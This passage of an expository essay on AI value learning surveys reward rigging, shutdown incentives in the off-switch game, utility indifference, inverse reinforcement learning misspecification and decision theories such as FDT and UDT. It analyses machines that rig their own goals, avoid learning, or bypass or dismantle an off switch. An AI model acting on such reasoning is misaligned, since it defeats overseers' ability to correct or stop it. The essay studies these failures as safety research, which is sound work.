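*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to machines that learn and act at the same time. Its example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever career the parent names. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a learning process riggable, and calls a process unriggable if nothing the learner does changes the goal it expects to end up with.

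A riggable learner may choose an action that is worse by every goal it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1. Whichever career is right, the child would do better by asking the father. But it asks the mother, because it compares a reward of 9 as a banker with a reward of 1 as a doctor.

Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. For example, a fair coin might decide whether a machine plays White or Black at chess, and the machine should want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals so that it will want its opponent to win. It will still want White to win half the time, so its expected goal has not changed. But the machine has an incentive to make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

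Armstrong and colleagues therefore want a stronger property, uninfluenceability, which requires the right goal to be a fact about the environment that the machine can discover but not change. They illustrate this with another envelope example. If the machine must maximise whatever somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what that was. If it must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. They fix the second instruction by telling the machine to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the machine on. The machine can still write a note, but the note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

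The idea was tested in a small simulated world where a robot could question either parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope. The counterfactual learner pursued whichever goal the mother would name if asked, and her answer was also used to measure the true reward of both learners.

| What the robot knows about the parents' answers | Ordinary learner's own estimate | Ordinary learner's true reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
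|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but the answer is unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided them and went straight for the money. By not asking, it could keep assigning some probability to money being the goal. When only the mother would say "banker", it walked over to hear an answer it already knew, which took a little time.

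The remedy requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, although being able to correct the machine along the way is one of the main attractions of learning. Designers must also define what counts as "asking" and as a "parent", and the machine needs a sound way to work out what would have happened without it. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing any design by asking whether the machine would gain by pressing a button that rewrote people's brains. According to the post, a machine would pass if it predicted changes in its values with a model that left out its own influence on them, though the post accepts that this is a strange way to reason.

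### Why a learner may stop itself from learning

A designer might try to avoid these incentives by having the machine always rate the future by its present beliefs about values. This would remove any gain from tampering, but also any gain from learning. Suppose the land machine is about to receive the residents' answer without giving up any value for it. If the answer is "housing", it will drain the marsh, which its present mixture rates at −2. If the answer is "wildlife", it will make the reserve, which the mixture rates at 2. Its future behaviour is therefore worth 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2 = −0.4 on average, while making the reserve now and ignoring the answer is worth 2. The machine would give up any amount of value less than 2.4 to avoid learning from the answer.

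Everitt and Hutter draw the same conclusion about an agent that updates its beliefs at each step and always acts on the latest ones. Its future selves would pursue different utility functions from its present self, so it would try to avoid learning, and in the extreme case would remove its own ability to learn. Dewey's rule, which uses the beliefs the agent will have at the end of each history, avoids this problem in its ideal form, but no practical machine can look through every complete history. *Value learners & wireheading* considers an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, and compares it to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due after that. In two years he would be worrying about the repayment, so his best plan today includes preventing that worry. Similarly, the post argues, the agent will want to stop its later selves from looking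 further ahead than it does now.

To keep the machine from manipulating its learning mechanism, Armstrong also proposes compensating it for every change to its utility function. When a signal replaces its utility function u with a new function v, the machine also receives a constant equal to the utility it expected under u minus the utility it expects under v. If it expected 10 from keeping u and expects 4 from v, it then scores outcomes by v − 4 + 10, so it still expects 10. The machine acts purely on u before the change and purely on v afterwards, and it never gains by causing or preventing the change.

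This is less restrictive than the conservation condition, because the machine can know which way its values will move. But a machine indifferent to changes in its values has no reason to maintain the equipment that changes them. It might let the equipment decay, or build assistants that lack it. It would also sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

### The off switch

People who can't be sure that a machine has learned the right values will want to be able to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Off-Switch Game* that a machine may want this too if it is uncertain about what people value. They build on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's utility, but the robot doesn't know exactly what that utility is and has to learn about it from what the human does.

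The robot in their game has an action in mind. It can take the action at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which scores 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. A rational human allows the action only if it will do good. Take the plan to drain the marsh, worth 10 with a probability of 0.6 and −20 with a probability of 0.4:

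- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore waits for the human to decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot has to treat the human's decision as evidence about the action. If it models the switch as going off at random, waiting can't be better than the best of the other two options.

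The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it disappears if the robot is sure of the human's utility and thinks the human might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. If the human makes the wrong decision a fixed share of the time, the land machine with the probabilities above will wait for anyone who is wrong less than about 43% of the time. If its probability that draining is good rises from 0.6 to 0.99, it will wait only for someone who is wrong less than about 2% of the time, and will otherwise drain the marsh.

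Without a common scale, how far a machine defers to people can also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If we keep the original probabilities but divide U2 by ten, the machine will bypass anyone who is wrong more than about 12% of the time.

A more serious objection is that the game assumes the robot starts with the right uncertainty. The human's utility is drawn from a probability distribution, and the robot's beliefs match that distribution exactly. Suppose the programmers forgot about wildlife, and every candidate in the machine's pool favours draining the marsh. If a resident reaches for the off switch, no candidate makes that sensible, so the machine concludes that the resident is mistaken and bypasses the switch. People most need an off switch when a machine has learned the wrong values, but a machine that learned them from plenty of evidence may be very sure of them.

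The programmers could respond by making the machine more uncertain, but only up to a point. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that the original model requires a balance, because a robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off, while one that is too uncertain consults the human so often that it is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention a reason for keeping the switch that would apply even if the robot knew the human's utility perfectly. The human may know some fact about the world that the robot doesn't, and may see that its plan would be disastrous. This reason holds only as long as the robot believes that people know things it does not, and a machine far more capable than people may not often believe that.

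Armstrong's method of compensation, originally a way to make a machine indifferent to an off button, doesn't depend on what the machine believes about human values. The designers adjust the machine's utility function so that being shut down is worth exactly as much to it as carrying on. Even a machine that is confident of the wrong values would then not resist shutdown, which is an advantage over relying on its uncertainty. But an indifferent machine, unlike an uncertain one, has no positive reason to keep the button working, and might take it apart if it needed raw materials.

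## Can people's values be inferred without knowing how they decide?

The robot in the off-switch game can learn from the human's choices only because its designers have told it either that the human is rational or how often the human is wrong. Nobody can give a machine such a simple account of real people. A machine that learns values from behaviour has to assume something about how values lead to choices, and if that assumption is wrong, it may learn the wrong values even from accurate observations.

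### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, and looks for behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers the reward function. Engineers often use it to copy an expert. Whether the inferred reward is what the expert cared about hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters a great deal for a value learner.

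The learner first describes the person's environment: the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, where each action is likely to lead, and how heavily the person discounts later rewards. It then records what the person does. It also needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for turning a reward function into behaviour. Finally, it searches for a reward function that the rule would turn into the recorded behaviour.

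*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes the three common models of how people decide. In the optimality model, the person always takes a best action. In the Boltzmann model, the person takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. In the maximal causal entropy model, the person seeks reward while keeping their behaviour varied.

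Suppose a woman can walk to work along a road or take a longer path past a marsh, and over ten days she takes the marsh path eight times. A learner that assumes she always chooses optimally must infer that she values the two routes equally, since she takes both. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that she values the marsh path more, by ln(8/2) ≈ 1.39. With β = 2, it infers a smaller difference of 0.69. If she prefers the road but takes the marsh path out of habit, both kinds of learner are wrong, and watching her for longer would not correct them.

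Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, were more optimistic. They took a Bayesian approach, assigning probabilities to the person's behaviour as well as to their preferences, and reported that they could determine preferences accurately even when the person acted suboptimally. But a Bayesian learner must start with assumptions about which behaviour goes with which preferences, and its accuracy depends on them.

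### The same behaviour with opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer without such a view. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They also assumed that the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, at least three explanations fit perfectly:

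- The planner is rational and picks the action with the highest reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner is anti-rational and picks the action with the lowest reward. The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner is indifferent and produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. The reward is 0 for everything.

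If the woman always takes the marsh path, a machine that accepts the rational explanation will help her take it. A machine that accepts the anti-rational explanation will try to stop her, and one that accepts the indifferent explanation will have no reason to do anything for her.

Any reward function fits a person's behaviour if we choose the planner to match. A machine that infers the wrong reward function could fall far short of the best it could have achieved, and this shortfall is called its regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any machine could have.

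Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour also generates it, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behaviour alone. Each of the three explanations above adds only a few lines to that program, so all three are among the simplest that fit.

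A realistic explanation would probably be longer, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affect how much that person will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this part of the argument. Their conclusions also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right answer had the shortest program.

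The problem of opposite values does not depend on the conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the correct planner and the correct reward function gives a new pair that predicts exactly the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot separate what a person wants from what the person wants to avoid. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that, in physics, a rival to general relativity that makes all the same predictions would be equally useful for predicting. But a value learner uses its theory to decide what to bring about, so it cannot treat opposite reward functions as interchangeable.

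To break the tie, the learner needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about people's rewards or planners that no observation could establish. People must share some of these, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. A fairly weak one is that people are roughly rational, with systematic departures that the learner can estimate. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one such method, which starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a biased person's behaviour.

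A learner might also examine the person's internal reasoning. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Alice's reasoning would show which is right, since it starts either from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the learner would have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents winning, which is the ontology identification problem applied to a brain instead of a machine's world-model.

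### Newcomb's problem as evidence about values

People's values are hard to infer even when they are perfectly rational, because philosophers disagree about what a rational person would do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which is named after the physicist William Newcomb and was published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969.

Suppose a person is offered two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected her to take that box alone. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and she knows all this.

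Causal decision theory rates an action by what it would cause. Her choice cannot change what is already in the box. If p is the probability that the million is there, then:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. Evidential decision theory rates an action by what she should expect to happen given that she takes it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there:

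- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) notes that the principle of dominance, which favours an option that is better in every case, conflicts with maximizing expected utility.

Suppose an observer watches her take one box and wants to know what she values. If he assumes that she follows causal decision theory, he must conclude that she wants less money or cares about something else, such as not looking greedy, because a causal decision theorist who simply wanted more money would have taken the extra $1,000. If he assumes that she follows evidential decision theory, he can explain her choice by a simple desire for more money.

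If she takes both boxes, the causal observer now sees ordinary greed, while the evidential observer sees someone who gave up an expected $979,000. The evidential observer can still believe that she likes money, but only if a million dollars is worth at most about 1% more to her than a thousand.

| | She takes one box | She takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Observer assumes causal decision theory | She does not simply want more money | She wants more money |
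| Observer assumes evidential decision theory | She wants more money | A million is worth hardly more to her than a thousand, or she wants something else |

An observer could treat her decision theory as unknown. Suppose he thinks the two theories are equally likely and that there is a 90% chance she wants more money and a 10% chance she wants less. If she takes one box, she is either evidential and wants more (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45) or causal and wants less (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The probability that she wants more money is therefore 0.45/0.50 = 90%, the same as before. Her choice raises the probability that she is evidential from 50% to 90%, but his opinion of her values still comes entirely from his starting assumption.

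His list of decision theories might also omit the one she uses. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects her to take just that box after seeing the money. Once she can see the money, evidential decision theory, like causal decision theory, recommends taking both boxes. If she leaves the $1,000 behind, neither theory can explain her choice by assuming she only wants more money, although people who reliably leave it usually end up richer.

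Existing methods tend to make the causal assumption without stating it. *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* argues that a naive learner would infer the reverse of the true preferences of someone who takes one box. It models the world as a situation followed by an action. If the contents of the box are part of the situation, they are the same for both actions, so taking both boxes always looks better by $1,000. The post acknowledges that this depends on how the designers set up the learner. A learner that recorded only what the person could see would find that a million dollars usually follows from taking one box.

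Few people will ever meet such a predictor, but a much less accurate one is enough to create the problem. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that the predictor need not be much better than chance if the stakes are high enough. With these amounts, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. More generally, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* calls a problem Newcomblike if an action provides evidence about the world beyond what the action causes. This can happen whenever other people guess what someone will do, or make decisions in a similar way to that person.

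Voting is an everyday example. Suppose that going to the polls costs a woman $10 worth of time, and her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. If she considers only what her vote causes, the trip is worthwhile only if the result is worth at least $100 million to her. But she may also treat her decision as evidence of what people like her will do. If going raises her estimate of her side's chances by 1 in 1,000, a result worth $10,000 is enough. An observer who assumes she reasons evidentially can therefore take her for someone with an ordinary interest in politics. An observer who assumes she reasons causally will probably conclude that she values the act of voting, and might build a machine that takes her to the polls and ignores the issues she cares about. The second observer could instead conclude that she cares about other people, since a benefit of $10 to each of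 10 million people also comes to $100 million. Real behaviour rarely separates the theories as clearly as Newcomb's problem does, which makes a mistake harder to notice.

### How far a wrong model distorts the answer

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so a value learner needs small errors in the model to cause only small errors in the values it infers. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that the optimality model tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model is more tolerant and still identifies the best courses of action as long as the person might take any action and is most likely to take the best ones. But a money-lover who reliably takes one box does not meet this condition if the learner thinks the boxes' contents are fixed, so allowing for random mistakes does not solve Newcomb's problem for the learner. If the learner has to rank all courses of action correctly, the Boltzmann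 model tolerates only a wrong value of β.

In these results, an inferred reward function was either right or wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how wrong it could be, using a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all courses of action alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about where the person's actions lead, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which point the two functions are close to unrelated. Both results apply to most common models of how people decide.

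Such small errors matter because some rewards have no effect on behaviour. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.9, so she values a reward one step away at 0.9 of its size. If entering a café gave her a reward of 900 and leaving at the next step gave her −1,000, the two would cancel (900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0), and she would act as if the café meant nothing to her. Now suppose the café really does mean nothing to her, but the learner uses a discount factor of 0.91 by mistake. Her indifference would then fit a reward of 910 for entering and −1,000 for leaving. At her real discount factor, that pair is worth 910 − 900 = 10 per visit, so a machine that maximised it would keep sending her into the café. Rewards a thousand times larger would fit her behaviour equally well, and the imaginary benefit would then outweigh everything she cares about.

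Skalse and Abate also proved that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, tiny errors in the record of a person's behaviour can make the inferred reward almost completely wrong. With β = 1, someone who prefers the marsh path by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. Skalse and Abate's distance measure ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts this reversal as much as the reversal of a strong preference, even though the person would hardly mind the mistake.

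The theorems concern the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee but don't show that a typical learner makes errors this large. A learner that considered only simple reward functions would exclude one that assigns 910 to entering a café and −1,000 to leaving it. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions, though the restricted set must still contain the person's real reward function. The results are still worrying because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and a learner would have to choose one.

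### Inferring values from other values

Behaviour also leaves most of a person's values untested. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx writes that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He can infer this without seeing the cousin run away from one, because a scorpion threatens health and bodily integrity, which he has good reason to think the cousin values.

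He proposes that machines should reason in the same way. The value of an outcome is what it is worth for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person values:

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value of outcome o in itself, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the expected value connected with xᵢ if o happens, minus the expected value if it does not. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her, she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, and the injection is worth −2. Vaccination is then worth −2 + (−5 − (−20)) = 13. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth −2. An ordinary learner might conclude that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding and keep vaccinating her after flu had died out. A machine that also inferred the reason for her preference would stop, and would infer that she wants to avoid flu in other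 ways too.

This is a promising way to infer what people value in outcomes nobody has faced, such as new kinds of catastrophe. So far it is a proposal with a formula but no working system. It also needs an account of what people believe. If someone smokes because he wrongly thinks it is harmless, the machine can trace the preference to the false belief, but that doesn't settle whether it should buy him cigarettes. The answer depends on what the machine should be trying to learn, not on how it makes inferences.

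The proposal also depends on a choice between decision theories. The simple form of Impact uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which makes it evidential. In Newcomb's problem, it values taking one box at $979,000 more than taking both. De Font-Reaulx prefers a version that measures the effect of changing o while leaving its causes as they were. Under that version, taking one box is worth $1,000 less than taking both. Someone has to choose the version that matches how the person reasons, or the machine will carry the mistake from one value to the next.

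### Asking people what they want

The person with the two boxes could settle the matter by saying that she would rather have a million dollars than a thousand. She can judge this without a view about predictors because she is comparing outcomes, not choosing an action. The labelled outcomes in Soares's inductive value learning avoid much of the difficulty in this section because they likewise do not depend on the person's decision theory.

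A learner can also use people's judgements to correct for weakness of will. Sotala describes a task in which children point to one of two trays and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. A learner that looked only at their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats, but it could find out that they prefer more by asking them.

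Speaking is also behaviour, so a learner needs a model of how statements come from values. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows everything the person would do, including everything the person would say, and their result still holds. The same record is equally consistent with a sincere person and with one who always says the opposite of what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions. Soares warns that a machine's operators may have poor insight into their own goals.

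The assumption that people usually mean what they say is still easier to accept than the assumption that they always act for the best. The two kinds of evidence also tend to fail in different ways. Habit and weakness of will distort what people do, while vanity and the wording of a question distort what they say. Skalse and Abate recommend combining inverse reinforcement learning with other data, and this difference is a reason to expect the combination to help, at least where the errors are independent.

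In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter suggested giving priority to people's stated judgements. The machine would first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out what they value, perhaps with time to think and protection from manipulation. It would then learn the rest of their values only from lives that went that way. The post's author replied that this assumes people may be mistaken in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. He thought this was a better model of human error than most, but said it could still be wrong. The commenter agreed, saying he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. The author answered that the machine might still come close enough to people's real values for the future to go very well.

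## Would a machine with the right values still need the right decision theory?

A machine that has learned its user's values perfectly still has to choose between actions, so the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory applies to the machine as well as to the user. If two machines share values and beliefs but differ on what would happen under the actions they don't take, one may serve its user much better than the other.

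### Defining what would have happened

Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) why counterfactuals are hard to define for a computer program. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so for every other action, somebody has to describe a world in which the program does something it does not do.

An agent that uses evidential reasoning supposes that it takes an action and works out what else is then likely to be true. If it can work out that it won't take the action, the action has a probability of 0, and the agent has to divide 0 by 0. A little uncertainty about what it will do doesn't reliably help. Demski and Garrabrant describe a machine that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects the other effects of damaged circuits if it goes right, and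 it keeps going left even if the right path is better.

Demski and Garrabrant also show how a program can fail at a much easier choice. The program values only money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to, takes the $5 if it can prove that this leads to more money, and otherwise takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5, because it finds a proof that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. That statement is true because the program does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. The reasoning looks circular, but a result called Löb's theorem makes it valid. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to lose money this way. The example shows that nobody has written down how people make the same choice without difficulty.

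Designers could force the machine to try each action occasionally and learn from the results. This works unless other people respond to the machine's habits. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who judges character very well. A single random theft might benefit the applicant, since nobody could have predicted it, but the interviewer won't hire someone who steals as a matter of policy.

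Causal reasoning avoids some of these difficulties. It represents the action as a single point in a diagram of causes and effects, cuts the links from the action's causes, sets the action directly, and follows the effects forward. Soares and Fallenstein object that a real machine's action comes from a great many transistors, so designers must decide which part of the world counts as the action. A model that leaves out the transistors may also miss some consequences, such as the machine overheating during a long calculation. They also object that causal reasoning ignores logical connections that aren't causal, such as the one between copies of a program.

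### Two copies with different users

Suppose Ann and Ben fish the same lake, and each has a copy of the same program to decide how much to catch. Each copy has learned its own user's values perfectly and cares only about that user's payoff. The copies can't communicate, and they know that they run the same program and face the same problem. The payoffs, with Ann's first, form a prisoner's dilemma:

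| | Ben's copy holds back | Ben's copy overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's copy holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann's copy overfishes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A causal reasoner treats the other copy's choice as fixed, since nothing it does now can affect it. If p is the probability that Ben's copy holds back, Ann's copy expects:

- Hold back: 3p
- Overfish: 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Overfishing is better by 1 + p, whatever p is, so Ann's copy overfishes. Ben's copy reasons the same way, and each user gets 1. If the copies instead treat their choices as linked, each compares 3 for holding back with 1 for overfishing, so both hold back and each user gets 3. More accurate values would not have helped the causal machines, because their values were already perfect.

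Holding back can be the better choice even when a machine isn't certain that it faces an exact copy, and real machines rarely will be. If the other machine makes the same choice with probability q, a machine that treats this as a reason to act expects 3q from holding back and q + 5 × (1 − q) from overfishing. Holding back is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, holding back is worth 2.7 and overfishing 1.4. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that a machine could face a dilemma like this with its own programmers, who know how it works and can often predict it. Machines may also come to face copies of themselves often, since successful software normally exists in many copies, as Oesterheld (2019) points out in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*.

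Many decision theorists still think a rational agent should defect against its own copy, because it does better by defecting whatever the copy does. This argument is stronger for an agent already facing the choice than for someone designing the agent. A programmer who writes the fishing program before anyone copies it determines how both machines behave, so even a causal reasoner would make it cooperate.

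### When values make the theories agree

Now suppose both copies value the sum of the two payoffs. The total is 6 if both hold back, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. Ann's copy gets a higher total by holding back, whatever Ben's copy does (6 rather than 5 if Ben's copy holds back, and 5 rather than 2 if it doesn't). Causal and evidential reasoning both lead the copies to hold back, and each user gets 3.

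Partial concern for the other user may not be enough to make a causal machine hold back. Suppose each copy values its own user's payoff plus w times the other user's. If the other copy holds back, holding back is better only when 3 + 3w is more than 5, so w must be above 2/3. If the other copy overfishes, w only has to be above 1/4. When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, a causal machine's choice depends on what it expects the other copy to do, while a machine that treats the choices as linked always holds back.

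How much the choice of decision theory matters can therefore depend on what the machine values. But designers can't give every machine impartial values to avoid the problem. Ann may not value Ben's catch as much as her own, and a machine that acted as if she did would have learned the wrong values.

Shared values don't remove every disagreement between decision theories either. Suppose the two copies must meet at one of two harbours. Each user gets 2 if they meet at the northern one, 1 if they meet at the southern one, and 0 if they miss each other. Both copies want the highest total. A causal machine that thinks its copy is more than 2/3 likely to go south will go south too. If both machines think this, they will meet there and each user will get 1 instead of 2. A machine that treats the two choices as linked will go north. Impartial values also wouldn't protect a machine from someone who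 threatens the things it values.

### Functional decision theory

Evidential reasoning does well with copies, but somebody can exploit it. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a machine that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the machine perfectly. He asks it for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and he predicts that it will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. The machine knows this rule. Once the request arrives, paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential machine pays, even though paying doesn't prevent the scandal. A machine disposed to pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one disposed to refuse.

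*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory meant to avoid the failures of both. Under this theory, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" When Ann's copy imagines holding back, it imagines the function producing that answer everywhere the function runs, including in Ben's copy. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too.

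In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows functional decision theory takes one box because the predictor has a model of the agent's decision function. Functional decision theory differs from evidential decision theory in cases such as the smoking lesion problem, which is set in an imaginary world where a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional agent smokes if it enjoys smoking, because the lesion does not contain a model of its decision.

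Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a thought experiment about commitments. A causal agent would commit to taking one box if it could do so before the predictor made its prediction, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would have no reason to commit to not smoking, because the commitment could not remove the lesion. The two problems therefore differ even by causal standards, but it does not follow that an agent who made no commitment should act as if it had.

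### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, combines the idea of choosing an algorithm's output with that of choosing a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation. The agent works out which policy would have been best before it observed anything and follows it, rather than picking the best action after each observation.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with another blackmail case. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and a trading machine $150 million each unless the machine pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the machine will pay. Once he has released it, a machine that reasons causally will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An updateless machine compares policies instead. It would lose $100 million under a policy of paying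 but nothing under a policy of refusing, because the researcher would never release the virus if he expected the machine to refuse.

Demski and Garrabrant give an example without threats. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. She loses p² dollars. If the card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her cards, Bob will say 50% every time and she will lose only 25 cents. An updateless agent keeps a low card hidden, even though it would lose less on that draw by showing it.

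### Objections

A common defence of taking both boxes is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone can invent a problem that rewards any decision rule, such as always choosing the alphabetically first action. They reply that Newcomb's predictor pays people for what they will do, however they decide, so anyone who reliably takes one box can become rich. This is a good reply to the claim that the problem is unfair, but it does not settle what to do once the boxes are full or empty.

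The philosopher William MacAskill presses that point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. It can see a bomb in the left box, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there only if it expected the agent to take the right box. The predictor's failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, according to *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box and burning to death. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows the exact outcome of each action should choose the action with the best result.

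A defender can reply by comparing policies. An agent that takes the left box will almost always find it empty and keep its $100, while an agent that takes the right box will always pay. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy on average, unless the agent values its life at more than $100 trillion trillion. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* stresses that the predictor and the agent depend on the same decision procedure. But the reply explains why somebody might want, beforehand, to be an agent that takes the left box, while MacAskill asks what the agent should do when it can see the bomb. His objection seems strongest if rational choice concerns single acts, and weaker if the aim is to design a machine that does well across many cases.

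Others doubt the theory as philosophy. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and the journal then rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz writes that he also thinks the theory is wrong.

Another difficulty is that nobody has fully defined the theories. Soares and Fallenstein ask in their agenda whether a program still counts as a copy if somebody rewrites it in another programming language, or if it makes the same choice only 98% of the time. One version of updateless decision theory searches for proofs of what each policy would lead to, so it doesn't have to identify copies. But a machine using it can do worse because it predicts well. Suppose a person and a machine each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives that many dollars if the total is at most 10. The person writes 9, trusting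 the machine to predict this, and the machine writes 1 because that is the most it can still get.

### Can an agent commit before it learns?

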